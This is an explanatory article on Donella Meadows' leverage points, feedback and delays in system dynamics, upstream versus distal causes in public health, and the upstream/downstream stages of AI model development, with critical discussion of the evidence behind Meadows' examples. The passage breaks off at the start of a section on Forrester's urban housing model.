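# Leverage points and the upstream–downstream distinction in systems thinking, public health and AI safety

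## Systems, causes and places to intervene

A leverage point is a place in a system where a small change produces a large change in how the whole system behaves. The term belongs to systems thinking, the study of how the parts of a factory, a fishery or a city act on one another over time. The American environmental scientist Donella Meadows did much to popularize it, and ranked twelve leverage points in order of power. Public health uses the metaphor of a river for a similar purpose. Practitioners urge one another to go "upstream", towards the source of an illness, because the patients they treat "downstream" have already been harmed.

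Both traditions address the practical problem of where to direct limited money, staff and political attention when a harm keeps recurring. For example, a plant lays off half its workers every few years, or a hospital treats one heart attack after another from the same few streets. Meadows looked for the answer in the structure of the system, and public health looks for it in the origins of the harm. Reformers often treat the two answers as one, which is a reason to learn the terms of each separately.

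### Stocks, flows, loops and delays

Meadows explained the basic terms with a bathtub. The water in the tub is a stock, a quantity that accumulates. The tap and the drain control the flows, which are the rates at which the stock fills and empties. The arithmetic is bookkeeping:

water at the end of a minute = water at the start + inflow − outflow

A bathtub keeps filling as long as water flows in faster than it drains out. If the tap adds 10 litres a minute and the drain removes 8, turning the tap down to 9 slows the gain from 2 litres a minute to 1, but the water still rises. The number of people living with heart disease is a similar stock, which new cases add to and deaths reduce. A country can therefore cut its rate of new cases and still have more patients every year. Better treatment can also increase the number of patients, because they live longer.

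Someone who wants 100 litres in the tub opens the tap when the level is low and closes it as the water nears the mark. The level and the tap then affect each other, which makes a feedback loop. This one is a balancing loop, which Meadows called a "negative feedback loop", because it pushes the stock back towards a goal. A thermostat works in the same way. In a reinforcing loop, Meadows' "positive feedback loop", growth causes more growth, or decline causes more decline. For example, £1,000 in a savings account at 5% interest earns £50 in the first year and £52.50 in the second, because the interest itself earns interest. "Positive" does not mean desirable here, and an epidemic in which each infected person infects several others is also a reinforcing loop.

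Balancing loops can work badly when the information in them arrives late, as anyone who has used a shower far from its boiler knows. Suppose a bather wants water at 38°C, finds it at 28°C, and every 30 seconds adjusts the tap by exactly the difference they feel. If the new water arrived before the next correction, a single adjustment of 10 degrees would be enough, but it takes a full minute to travel along the pipe.

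| Time (seconds) | Temperature the bather feels | Correction | New tap setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28°C | +10 | 38°C |
| 30 | 28°C | +10 | 48°C |
| 60 | 38°C | none | 48°C |
| 90 | 48°C | −10 | 38°C |
| 120 | 48°C | −10 | 28°C |
| 150 | 38°C | none | 28°C |
| 180 | 28°C | +10 | 38°C |

At 30 seconds the bather still feels the old cold water and adds another 10 degrees to a correction that was already sufficient. The surplus heat arrives a minute later, the bather overcorrects in the other direction, and the shower swings between 28 and 48 degrees every three minutes for as long as the bather keeps correcting this way. The boiler hasn't changed, and each turn of the tap is a sensible response to the water on the bather's skin. A shorter pipe would stop the swings, and so would smaller corrections. If the bather corrects only half the gap each time, the same shower overshoots to 40.5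 degrees and then settles close to 38.

Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built the discipline of system dynamics on this kind of reasoning. He had worked on feedback controls for radar antennae and gun mounts during the Second World War, and moved to MIT's new management school in 1956. Forrester recalled in *The beginning of system dynamics* that managers from General Electric asked him there why their household appliance plants ran round the clock in one year and dismissed half their workers a few years later. (The System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics* places the plants in Kentucky and gives the employment cycle as three years.) The usual explanation was the business cycle. Forrester drew columns for inventories, employees and orders on a notebook page, applied the company's own hiring and stocking rules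 week by week, and found that employment could swing even when incoming orders stayed constant. His calculation showed that the company's rules were enough to cause the swings, though it could not prove that the business cycle played no part. Forrester's *Industrial Dynamics* followed in 1961, and Lane (2022), in *Fons et origo*, treats it as the field's founding publication. In the late 1960s Forrester turned to cities. His urban model implied that low-cost housing deepened poverty, because it used up land where employers could have created jobs while drawing in people who needed them. The first city officials to hear this were mostly hostile. A meeting in 1970 with the Club of Rome, a group concerned with the future of the planet, led him to model the whole world economy. His former student Dennis Meadows directed the larger study that followed, *The Limits to Growth*, which Donella Meadows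 co-wrote.

### Causal chains and the grades of prevention

Medicine more often arranges causes in a line, as it does for coronary heart disease. Most heart attacks happen when a clot blocks one of the arteries that feed the heart muscle, usually at a spot where a fatty deposit in the artery wall has ruptured. These deposits build up over decades, and faster in people who smoke or have high blood pressure or high cholesterol. People smoke partly because of the price of cigarettes, the habits of their friends and the advertisements they grew up with. Tobacco companies paid for those advertisements out of their marketing budgets, and the law allowed them to.

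The clot is a proximal cause of the heart attack, meaning that it acts on the outcome directly. The advertising law is a distal cause, which acts only through intermediate steps. Most links in the chain are proximal or distal only relative to other links. Smoking, for example, is distal compared with the clot but proximal compared with the law. Ross and Kendler (2023), in *Proximal and Distal Causes in Medicine*, describe this as a common framework for research on the social causes of illness, with social factors at the distal end, upstream of the biology. They also note the difficulty of explaining, within this framework, how something as large as a labour market affects an individual's arteries.

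The epidemiologist Nancy Krieger argued in 2008 that her colleagues should drop the words "proximal" and "distal" as deeply confused, and Ross and Kendler accept many of her criticisms. The World Health Organization's model of health shows one weakness of the framework. *Upstream Policy Changes to Improve Population Health and Health Equity* describes the model as running from social structure and public policy to living conditions, behaviour, biology and health care, but some of the influences run in both directions. Someone who has a heart attack can lose their job, and the loss of income can then worsen the housing and diet that helped to bring on the illness. A straight chain cannot represent this reinforcing loop, though it remains useful for the narrower purpose of listing the points at which somebody could have intervened.

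Doctors sort those interventions by how far the disease has progressed. Primary prevention acts before the disease begins, such as by keeping a teenager from taking up smoking. Secondary prevention catches it after it has begun but before the patient notices symptoms, as when a scan finds calcium in the coronary arteries of a 55-year-old who feels well and a doctor prescribes a statin to lower cholesterol. Tertiary prevention limits the damage once the illness is established, such as through supervised exercise after a heart attack. Cardiologists, however, often use "secondary prevention" to mean drugs that prevent a second heart attack, which this scheme would count as tertiary. The stage of the disease doesn't determine how distal a cause the intervention addresses. Talking one person out of starting to smoke and taxing cigarettes are both primary prevention, but the tax acts several links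 further back in the causal chain.

The river metaphor came from American medical sociology, which was then a young field. Syme (2005), in *The social determinants of disease*, remembers being one of four fellows in a new training programme at Yale, and then the first sociologist employed by the US Public Health Service. According to the Milbank Memorial Fund, the sociologist John McKinlay and the statistician Sonja McKinlay had encountered Thomas McKeown's work in Britain. McKeown held that specific medical measures had done little to reduce overall death rates, and the McKinlays wondered whether the same was true of the United States. In 1975 the American Heart Association published John McKinlay's conference paper on the social causes of heart disease, *A Case For Refocusing Upstream* (1975). It opens with a story from his friend Irving Zola about a physician too busy pulling drowning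 people out of a river to see who is pushing them in. McKinlay distinguished three levels of social causes: the family and its networks, neighbourhoods and organisations, and the political economy. He focused on the political economy because social scientists had begun to study the economics of health care but were neglecting the economics of illness. Van Schalkwyk, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Who the hell is upstream pushing them all in?*, find the metaphor everywhere in public health research and policy, but think that much of its original meaning has been lost.

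### From training an AI model to using it

People who work on AI safety also use the terms "upstream" and "downstream", and their usage depends on how companies make and sell general-purpose models, which are trained for many tasks and can be built into many products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides this process into six stages. Developers and data workers first gather and clean a huge collection of text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns patterns from that collection. Post-training then adjusts the model's behaviour, partly with selected examples and partly by rewarding outputs that the developers want and penalising those they do not. In the integration stage, a company builds the model into a working system by adding such things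 as a chat window, web access and filters against harmful content. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that contains several models. Deployment makes the system available to users, and the company then monitors its performance and updates it.

These stages overlap, and different organisations may carry them out. The developer trains the model, and the deployer puts it to use in a product or service. For example, a shop whose customer-service chatbot runs on another company's model is a deployer, and that company is the developer. One firm can be both, as when an AI company sells its own chatbot or uses its own model internally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also uses the term "downstream AI developer" for someone who builds on another's model. "Downstream" there means further along the supply chain, regardless of who causes or suffers a harm.

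Many AI safety researchers use "upstream" to refer to the model and its training. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts this with "downstream" work on the safety of a particular system in its context of use. Sociotechnical critics, who study a technology together with the people, organisations and rules through which it has its effects, apply "upstream" further back, to the institutions, incentives and social conditions that shape what companies build and how others use it.

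## Meadows' twelve places to intervene in a system

*Leverage Points* (Meadows, 1999) defines a leverage point as a place in a system where "a small shift in one thing can produce big changes in everything". Those changes may be unwelcome. Meadows retold Forrester's account of how he would often analyse a company and find a leverage point, perhaps in its inventory policy or its way of managing staff, then go there and discover that people were already paying it a lot of attention and pushing it hard in the wrong direction. Meadows thought political leaders did the same with economic growth, treating it as the cure for poverty and environmental damage, when in Forrester's world model it was one of the causes.

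The list began at a meeting about world trade that discussed the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and the World Trade Organization. Meadows distrusted these agreements, and complained in a newspaper column that NAFTA protected workers and the environment only weakly, and GATT not at all. At the meeting she grew more and more annoyed that people were inventing a huge new system without any idea how it would behave, and that the proposed remedies were small adjustments to numbers and some weak balancing loops. She wrote nine "places to intervene in a system" on the flip chart. One person in the room called the list brilliant, and another said "Huh?"

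Meadows published a nine-item version in the magazine *Whole Earth* as *Places to Intervene in a System* (1997), which Nonprofit Quarterly later reprinted. The 1999 paper has twelve items. The two texts also differ on what she wrote on the flip chart, as the ranks below show. A rank of 1 is the most powerful, and a dash marks a missing item.

| Place to intervene | Flip chart, as Meadows gave it in 1999 | 1997 article | 1999 paper |
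|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers (taxes, subsidies, standards) | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Buffers | – | within 8 | 11 |
| Physical structure | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Delays | – | within 9 | 9 |
| Strength of balancing loops | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Strength of reinforcing loops | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Information flows | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Rules | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Power over the rules | 3 | within 4 | within 5 |
| Self-organisation | – | 3 | 4 |
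| Goals | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Paradigms | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Power to transcend paradigms | – | 0 | 1 |

The largest difference is the rank of physical structure, which is above both kinds of feedback loop in the 1999 account of the flip chart but second from the bottom in the 1997 article. Meadows admitted that her first list was "not exactly tightly reasoned", and that comments from systems analysts and activists had led her to add, delete and reorder items. *Thinking in Systems* (2008), which an editor prepared for publication after Meadows' death in 2001, keeps the twelve in their 1999 order. The order is an experienced modeller's judgement. Meadows said that the list distilled decades of analysis by many people, but none of the three versions contains a scoring method or a set of cases from which a reader could derive the order. Researchers now often call the items near the bottom "shallow" and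 those near the top "deep".

### Numbers, buffers, physical structure and delays

Meadows ranks numbers last. Systems analysts call them parameters, and they determine how fast something flows in or out of a system. Examples include the minimum wage, the area of land that a state protects and the amount of pollution that an air-quality standard permits. Changing a number changes the speed of a flow but not the goals, information and feedback loops that govern what people do next, so the system usually carries on in its old pattern. Meadows wrote that after decades of the strictest air-quality standards in the world, the air in Los Angeles was less dirty but still not clean. She put most changes of personnel at this level too, because a new president adjusts the same parameters in the same system. She guessed that as much as 99% of our attention goes to numbers.

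Los Angeles is an awkward example, though, because less dirty air helps people with asthma even if the city's economy works as it did before. Meadows looked for changes in the behaviour of a whole system, such as an end to stagnation or runaway growth, and by that measure the standards had failed. A doctor who counted hospital admissions might have called them a success. Meadows partly conceded this when she wrote that numbers can matter a great deal in the short term, and to the individual "standing directly in the flow".

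She also made an exception for numbers in a critical range. Suppose an epidemic has 100 cases and each infected person infects 1.1 others on average. The twentieth round of infection then produces about 670 new cases. If a change in behaviour reduces the average to 0.9, the twentieth round produces 12, and the outbreak is dying out. The same reduction of 0.2 would achieve little if it took the average from 3 to 2.8, because the disease would still spread explosively. Meadows' own examples were interest rates and birth rates, which control how fast reinforcing loops run. She reported that in the world model, raising the growth rate of capital far enough turned steady growth into oscillation, and raising it slightly more produced chaos, but only at growth rates equivalent to doubling the economy within a year. She thought critical numbers were much rarer than people suppose, since most systems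 have evolved or been designed to stay well away from such ranges.

Buffers, eleventh on the list, are stocks that are large relative to the flows through them. Adding fifty litres to a straight-sided tank raises the level by 5% if the tank holds 1,000 litres, but by 50% if it holds 100. Rivers flood more often than lakes for this reason. People keep savings, and shops keep goods in the back room, for the same protection. A bigger buffer makes the system steadier but slower to respond, and it can be expensive to build or maintain. Policy cannot change some buffers, such as the calcium in the soils of the eastern United States, which is too scarce to neutralise much acid rain.

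The tenth place is the physical structure of the system, meaning the arrangement of its stocks and the flows between them. Hungary's planners laid out the country's roads so that all traffic from one side to the other had to pass through central Budapest, which limited what traffic lights, speed limits and exhaust filters could do about the city's congestion and bad air. Rebuilding can have large effects. Meadows admired the energy analyst Amory Lovins, who saved energy by straightening bent pipes and widening narrow ones, and she wrote in 1999 that refitting every building in the United States in this way would let the country close at least half its power plants. (*Thinking in Systems* has the more cautious "many".) Some structures cannot be rebuilt. For example, a country with a large generation of 64-year-olds will have a large generation of 65-year-olds next year.

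Delays are ninth on Meadows' list, and their effect depends on how fast the rest of the system is changing. If a power plant takes six years to build and the electricity company expects demand to grow by 5% a year, it orders enough capacity for demand 34% above today's. If demand then grows by only 2% a year, the company will have 19% more capacity than its customers need when the plant opens, and the plant will last for thirty years. If the plant took two years to build, the same forecasting error would leave a surplus of 6%. Meadows blamed such delays for the long swings between shortage and glut in almost every country's electricity industry. Shortening a delay can also make swings worse. She feared that faster transfers of money and information in financial markets would have this effect on prices, because traders would overreact to every movement.

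Meadows' reason for ranking buffers, physical structure and delays so low has nothing to do with weak effects. She wrote that there is leverage, "sometimes magical", in changing the size of a buffer, that physical structure can have an enormous effect, and that she would rank delays high if people could change them more easily. The storage capacity of a dam, as she put it, is cast in concrete. Numbers have the opposite problem, since a parliament can change a tax rate in an afternoon but usually achieves little by it. The ranking therefore combines two quantities, which a simple formula separates:

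leverage = size of the effect ÷ effort needed to bring it about

Meadows never wrote this down, but she reasoned this way about the lower half of the list. This reasoning also explains her remark that the leverage in physical structure lies in designing it properly in the first place. Moving a road costs almost nothing during planning but a great deal after construction. The effect on traffic is the same either way, so the road's rank depends on when somebody intervenes.

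### Feedback loops

The eighth place and those above it concern information and control rather than physical things, and Meadows expected them to offer more leverage. The eighth is the strength of balancing loops. A thermostat loop consists of a goal (the temperature setting), a sensor that detects when the temperature departs from it, and a furnace that responds. A more accurate sensor, a quicker response or a bigger furnace each makes the loop stronger. The strength a loop needs depends on the disturbance it has to correct. A heating system that works well on a winter's day will fail if someone opens all the windows, and traditional limits on fishing worked until sonar and drift nets allowed a few boats to catch the last fish. Meadows concluded that stronger industries need stronger governments to control them. She also warned against removing balancing loops on the grounds that they are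 expensive and rarely operate. A nuclear power plant can run for years without using its emergency cooling system, so removing the system would seem harmless until there was an accident.

The seventh place is the gain of reinforcing loops, or how much further growth each round of growth produces. Meadows thought that slowing such a loop usually works better than strengthening the balancing loops that oppose it, much as a driver going too fast should slow down before asking for better brakes. Her main social example was wealth. Rich people collect interest, pay accountants to reduce their taxes and give their children good educations, and each of these advantages helps to produce the next. Suppose one household has £100,000 and another £10,000, and both earn 5% a year. In thirty years the gap grows from £90,000 to about £389,000. If a progressive tax takes 40% of the richer household's interest,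 its savings grow at 3% and the gap reaches about £200,000. Meadows regarded anti-poverty programmes as weak balancing loops and preferred progressive income tax, inheritance tax and good public education, which weaken the reinforcing loop. The example only partly supports her view, because the tax slows the growth of the gap without closing it, and a sufficiently generous anti-poverty programme could do as much.

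Taxes appear at several places on Meadows' list. She named them among the numbers in twelfth place, recommended pollution taxes as a way to strengthen balancing loops, and credited progressive taxes with weakening a reinforcing loop. In second place, she quoted Forrester's saying that a country's actual tax payments will match its shared idea of fairness, however its tax law is written. The rank of a tax depends on what it does in a particular system, so a reformer cannot look it up on the list without first understanding how that system behaves.

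### Information flows

An information flow, the sixth place on the list, gives people knowledge they previously lacked, so that they can respond to it. Meadows illustrated this with an estate of identical houses. Some had the electricity meter in the basement, and others had it in the front hall, where residents could see its wheel turn faster when they used more power. Families with a hall meter used 30% less electricity, at the same prices. She argued that the hall meter created a new loop between a family's use of electricity and its knowledge of that use, rather than adjusting a number or strengthening an existing loop.

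The evidence for this story is thin. Meadows introduces it in the 1997 and 1999 texts with "the story goes". *Thinking in Systems* sets it in a suburb near Amsterdam during the energy crisis of the early 1970s, and gives the difference as one-third in one chapter and 30% in another. The book's only source is a note in which Meadows says that someone told her the story at a conference in Kollekolle, Denmark, in 1973. She doesn't name the suburb or say how many houses it had. She describes the families as similar, but also says that the reason for the two positions of the meter was unknown, so the houses may have differed in some other way that affected their electricity use.

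An experiment in the same city gives the general idea some support. MIT's *Study shows how households can cut energy costs* (2025) reports that Amsterdam households given coaching and better data about their energy use cut their energy expenses by half overall, and three-quarters of them escaped energy poverty. But the coaching may have contributed to the savings, and expenses can halve without consumption halving. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a family would save just by having its meter moved upstairs, and the 30% figure is still anecdotal.

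Meadows' second example, the Toxics Release Inventory, is publicly documented. It began with a 1986 US law that required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals every year. The first figures came out in July 1988, and local newspapers used them to list the worst polluters. Meadows wrote that no law prohibited the emissions and nobody paid a fine, yet by 1990 emissions had dropped by 40%. One chemical company cut its own by 90% to get off such a list.

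Later figures cast doubt on a fall of that size by 1990. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the inventory, has changed the number of chemicals on it several times, so a fair comparison must include only the original ones. On that basis, releases fell by 42% between 1988 and the late 1990s, according to the Mackinac Center, a US think tank. If they had already fallen by 40% by 1990, they would have barely changed afterwards, yet Meadows wrote in 1999 that emissions had kept going down. *Thinking in Systems* cites Philip Abelson's article "Major Changes in the Chemical Industry", in the journal *Science*, as her source, so the 40% may describe that industry alone. The Mackinac Center found that chemical companies had made the largest cuts of any industry. The figure may also refer only to air pollution, whereas the inventory covers water and land as well.

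The factories' reports may also be inaccurate. The book gives the fall as 40% "at least as reported, and presumably also in fact", a caution missing from the earlier texts. The inventory consists of companies' own estimates. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' page *EPA's Toxics Release Inventory Doesn't Offer Full Picture of Pollution*, these sometimes greatly understate the pollution, and whole industries don't have to report. A change in the reporting rules can also make releases appear to fall. OMB Watch, in *EPA Releases 2004 Toxic Release Inventory, Draws Questionable Conclusions*, noted that the small drop in the 2004 figures came mainly from new reporting standards for mining, without which releases would have risen slightly.

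Even if emissions really fell, publicity may not have been the cause. The inventory began in the same year as the duty to disclose, so it contains no earlier trend for comparison. The emissions were also more regulated than Meadows implied. The journalist Cristine Russell reported in the law's early days that many toxic air pollutants had no specific rules, but that others required permits or the "best available" control technology. *Toxic Substances*, a report by the US General Accounting Office, describes a voluntary scheme from the early 1990s in which the EPA asked companies to cut their emissions of 17 chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. This scheme could account for some of the later reductions. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a study of petroleum refineries, Bui treats the idea that disclosure caused the reductions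 as a common belief that still needed testing.

Companies also seem to have reduced their releases without producing much less waste. In *Toxics Release Inventory Shows Need For Pollution Prevention* (1998), the Environmental Defense Fund thought the fall was probably due to "end of pipe" controls, which capture pollutants after the factory has made them. If so, publicity may have changed what factories released without much changing how they made their products. Reported releases did fall substantially over the inventory's first decade, and it's plausible that embarrassment contributed. But this evidence doesn't fully support Meadows' claim that information alone cut releases by 40% in two years.

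Meadows advised that information has to reach the right people in a form that makes them act. If farmers who share an underground water supply learn that the level is dropping, each may pump faster to get their share before it runs out. She preferred a water price that rises steeply once pumping exceeds the rate at which rain refills the supply. She also pointed out that some signals make matters worse. As fish become scarce, their price rises, which makes it more profitable to catch the last of them.

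### Rules, self-organisation, goals and paradigms

Rules are in fifth place, and include incentives, punishments and limits on what people may do. Raising a fine from £50 to £60 changes a number, but making company directors personally liable for pollution changes a rule, because it gives different people a reason to care. Meadows asked her students to imagine a college where students graded the teachers, or where a whole class received a single grade. The same people would soon behave differently. Whoever writes the rules therefore has great power, which is why lobbyists gather when Congress drafts laws. Her main complaint about the trade agreements was that corporations had designed the rules for their own benefit, mostly in meetings closed even to journalists, so the rest of society had no way to correct them.

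Self-organisation, the ability of a system to change its own structure by adding new loops, rules or physical parts, ranks fourth. The immune system, for instance, can develop responses to some threats it has never met. Self-organisation works through variety and selection. Evolution starts with a large stock of DNA, produces variants by mutation, and keeps those that survive and reproduce. In technology, the stock is scientific knowledge, human creativity produces the variants, and markets and funding bodies select among them. People can't easily command such a process, but they can protect the variety it needs by preserving species and cultures and leaving room for experiments. Meadows noted that this is unpopular with those in charge because it means losing control over the outcome.

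The goals of the system rank third. Every balancing loop has its own small goal, such as a thermostat's setting, and changing it affects only that part of the system. The goal of the whole system affects everything beneath it. Meadows thought that most corporations misdescribe their goal as making profits, which she considered only a condition of staying in business. In her view, their real aim was to grow and bring more of the world under their control. Her remedy was a higher goal of keeping the market competitive, which has to override each company's goal of eliminating its rivals.

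Meadows thought that new people usually make little difference to a system, but that a leader can sometimes change its goal. Her example was Ronald Reagan, who repeatedly insisted that the aim was to get government "off our backs", and changed political debate well beyond the United States. The example is weaker than she needed, because she granted in the same passage that larger changes, including the growing power of corporations over government, had allowed him to do this. If those changes were already under way, Reagan's speeches may have expressed the new goal more than they produced it.

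Paradigms, in second place, are the shared beliefs that give rise to goals and rules. People rarely state them because everyone already holds them. "Growth is good" and the idea that a person can own land are examples. Changing a paradigm makes different goals and structures seem natural. Meadows wrote that the Egyptians built pyramids because they believed in an afterlife, and that we build skyscrapers because we believe space in city centres is enormously valuable. She borrowed a method for changing paradigms from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of scientific revolutions. The reformer keeps pointing to the failures of the old view, speaks loudly and confidently from the new one, places people who share it in positions of influence, and wastes no time on reactionaries. She added that systems modellers change their own paradigms by building a model, which forces them to look at the system from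 outside.

Meadows ranked the power to transcend paradigms highest. She added it apologetically in 1997, as number 0, and in 1999 it became the first of the twelve. She meant recognizing that no paradigm is true, including one's own, and compared this to Buddhist enlightenment. Someone who grasps this can choose whichever paradigm helps achieve their purpose.

It's hard to see this as an intervention like the other eleven, which are all things in a system that a reformer can alter, such as a tax rate, a road, a law or a common belief. Here only the reformer's state of mind changes, and Meadows doesn't explain how that change would spread to a fishery or a trade regime. Reformers are themselves parts of the system, especially when they hold office, and a minister who can drop a failing theory may govern better than one who can't, but the minister still has to change a goal, a rule or a number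 before anyone else is affected. The item also conflicts with the advice just below it. Kuhn's method requires assurance in the new paradigm, and someone who believes that no paradigm is true will have trouble sincerely expressing it. As evidence, Meadows mentions people who threw off addictions, brought down empires or were burned at the stake, but many of those who brought down empires were surely convinced of a single idea. The item makes more sense as a warning to the list's users against becoming attached to their own models of the system.

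### How firm the order is

Meadows anticipated the objection that if delays rank low because they are hard to change, paradigms should rank last rather than near the top, since they may be harder to change than anything else. She answered that nothing about changing a paradigm is physical, expensive or even slow, and that in one person it can happen in a millisecond. But she conceded that whole societies resist challenges to their paradigms harder than they resist anything else.

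The concession undermines most of the answer, because the paradigm in Forrester's saying is a belief that people share, and one taxpayer who changes their mind about fairness has no effect on what the country pays in tax. Changing the shared belief means persuading millions of people, which can take generations. Meadows ranked delays and physical structure lower because they are hard to change, but she didn't do the same for paradigms. Treating all the items alike would change the published order. Ranking them by size of effect alone would move the physical items up, while counting difficulty for every item might move paradigms down a long way, though how far would depend on the society and the belief.

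Meadows claimed less for the order of her list than many people who cite it. She wrote that the list was tentative and its order "slithery", and that every item had exceptions that could move it up or down. She called it an invitation to think more broadly about change, not a recipe. She also warned that systems resist change more strongly at the higher points, so an attempt there may be more likely to fail even when success would achieve more. Suppose a campaign to change a nation's idea of fair taxation would, if it succeeded, do twenty times as much good as a new tax credit, but has a 1% chance of success, while the credit has a 50% chance. On average, the credit then does two and a half times as much good. In the 1997 article, Meadows described running up and down the list herself, trying out leverage points wherever she could find them.

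## Whether deeper leverage points are more effective

Meadows expected that changing a system's goals or paradigms would change the system more than adjusting taxes or standards. Whether she was right depends partly on what "leverage" means. People use the word for the size of an effect, the effect per unit of effort, how long the effect lasts, and how much of the system it reaches.

Size of effect, effect per unit of effort, and reach can rank interventions very differently. Suppose a city wants fewer road deaths. Speed cameras would prevent 4 deaths a year and cost £1 million a year, while rebuilding the worst junctions would cost £20 million once and prevent 10 deaths a year for forty years. Rebuilding has the larger effect, but in the first year it prevents only 0.5 deaths per £1 million, compared with 4 for the cameras. Over forty years it prevents 20 deaths per £1 million, while the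 cameras still prevent only 4. Neither has much reach, because people keep driving to the same places in the same cars. A planning rule that let shops open near houses might prevent few deaths for years, yet change journeys, air quality and rents. Meadows defines leverage points by their reach ("big changes in everything"), but she ranks delays and physical structure low because of the effort needed to change them.

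Economists have a standard measure for the first of these meanings, the elasticity:

elasticity = (change in outcome ÷ outcome) ÷ (change in lever ÷ lever)

If a 10% rise in the price of cigarettes cuts sales by 4%, the elasticity is −0.4. Because both changes are proportions, elasticity can compare levers measured in different units, such as prices and speed limits. It leaves out what the change cost, how long it lasted and what else it affected. The result can also depend on how someone describes the lever. If a country raises its protected land from 1% to 2% of its territory and a rare bird becomes 1% more common, the elasticity with respect to protected land is 0.01. For the same change, the elasticity with respect to unprotected land, which fell from 99% to 98%, is about −1. Elasticity also applies only to levers that have a quantity. A goal or a paradigm can't be raised by 1%, so elasticity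 can't compare the top of Meadows' list with the bottom.

### The same change at different depths

A single lever can also have very different elasticities at different settings. Epidemiologists estimate the final size of an epidemic with the equation

z = 1 − exp(−Rz)

where R is the number of people each case infects at the start, when nobody is immune, and z is the share of the population that eventually catches the disease. The reasoning is short. If a share z of a town falls ill and each of them exposes R others, the average resident has Rz exposures. When exposures fall at random, the chance of escaping all of them is exp(−Rz), and the people who escape make up the remaining 1 − z of the town. The equation assumes that everybody mixes with everybody else and that nobody changes their behaviour as the disease spreads.

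| Fall in R | Share infected before | Share infected after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 to 2.8 | 94% | 92.5% | 0.25 |
| 1.2 to 1.0 | 31% | 0% | 6 |

R falls by 0.2 in both rows. In a town of 100,000 people, the first reduction spares roughly 1,500 people and the second about 31,000. The second has a much larger effect because it falls in the critical range for which Meadows made an exception. A result of zero means no large outbreak, though small clusters can still occur.

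This difference does not depend on the depth of the intervention. R ranks last on Meadows' list as a number, but seventh as the gain of the epidemic's reinforcing loop. A health ministry could lower it by requiring masks, which is a rule, or by publishing local case counts, which is an information flow. Either measure would prevent the same outbreak if it lowered R from 1.2 to 1.0.

Deeper leverage points don't necessarily have longer-lasting effects. If a temporary mask rule prevents an epidemic, almost everyone is still susceptible when the ministry lifts it, and the next infected traveller can start one. Better ventilation in schools and offices would keep working, although Meadows would probably have classed it as physical structure, five places below rules on her list of leverage points.

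### Four levels of depth

Much of the recent research uses a shorter list from *Leverage points for sustainability transformation* (Abson, Fischer and colleagues, 2017), which groups Meadows' twelve places into four levels of three. The farming examples below are based on *Using a leverage points perspective to compare social-ecological systems* (Fischer, Abson and colleagues, 2022), a study of rural landscapes in Australia, Romania and Ethiopia.

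| Level, from shallow to deep | Meadows' places | Example from farming |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Numbers, buffers, physical structure | How much fertiliser farmers use |
| Feedbacks | Delays, balancing loops, reinforcing loops | How much farm run-off a lake can absorb and stay clear |
| Design | Information flows, rules, self-organisation | Whether farmers can organise themselves to share a pasture |
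| Intent | Goals, paradigms, the power to transcend them | Whether a country aims to export more food or to feed itself |

One argument for intervening at deeper levels is that they constrain shallower ones. A system's intent shapes its design, its design determines its feedbacks, and all three limit which parameters anyone can change and by how much. Fischer and colleagues illustrate this with the European Union's Common Agricultural Policy. Critics complained that its environmental measures did too little to halt the loss of wildlife, and Fischer and colleagues blame the policy's design, which favours large industrial farms. If they are right, the same measures would achieve more under a different design, but that doesn't show that a new design would protect any wildlife without them.

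Abson and colleagues listed the strength of this constraint among the questions that needed more research, along with whether acting on one level works as well as acting on several. Five years later, Fischer and colleagues still described the greater influence of the deeper levels as a hypothesis. They found major problems at the levels of design and intent in all three landscapes, but they were sorting findings from their own earlier publications and admitted some subjectivity in the sorting. A reformer can also know that a problem lies in a system's goals without knowing how much money or effort it would take to change them, or whether the attempt would succeed.

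*Leverage points for sustainability transformation: a review on interventions in food and energy systems* (Dorninger, Abson and colleagues, 2020) is the most cited count of shallow and deep interventions. From 1,906 articles, the reviewers kept 301 empirical studies of attempts or proposals to make these systems more sustainable, 129 on food and 172 on energy. They classified 41% of interventions as changes to parameters, 17% to feedbacks, 37% to design and 5% to intent, counting some interventions at more than one level. The largest group within design consisted of proposals to produce or share more knowledge, which the reviewers thought reflected a natural bias among scientists.

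Dorninger and colleagues concluded that research needs to address goals and rules much more directly. But their percentages show how often researchers studied each kind of intervention, and an intervention can be rare because it is neglected or impractical. The search may also have favoured shallow interventions, since each article had to describe an explicit intervention and draw on empirical evidence. Those requirements are easier to meet when studying a new boiler than when studying a change in how people think about prosperity.

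The studies in the review linked lower emissions, more efficient technology and new income mainly to changes in parameters, while more than half of the interventions that were linked to a shift in norms targeted intent. The second result is nearly true by definition. The first isn't good evidence that changing parameters works better than deeper interventions, because the review mixed outcomes that researchers had observed with outcomes they had only proposed. Dorninger and colleagues called research on parameters indispensable, and noted that people who change their values don't always change what they do.

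The percentages make the classifications look firmer than they are. In *Transformative potential of conservation actions*, Arponen and Salomaa (2023) used their own expertise and the literature to place standard types of conservation work on Meadows' longer list of twelve leverage points. They placed laws and regulations at nine of the twelve points, and outreach and communications at all twelve. If outreach can work at every depth, its depth can't explain how effective it is. They also had to narrow some of Meadows' categories to keep them useful. For example, she had treated protecting species' habitats as a balancing loop, which would put every conservation project in eighth place.

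Shorter lists make the problem worse in one respect. *How do local authority plans to tackle obesity reflect systems thinking?* warns that a condensed category such as "system structure" can combine physical structures with relationships and information flows, which probably need different kinds of intervention. The study used Meadows' original list instead, but left out the power to transcend paradigms because local government was unlikely to take on that task.

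### Forrester's city and the wrong direction

A powerful leverage point helps only people who know which way to push it. Forrester had complained about companies that push leverage points the wrong way, and in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (1971) he extended this complaint to social systems in general. His urban example was housing, from the city model he had published in *Urban Dynamics* (1969).

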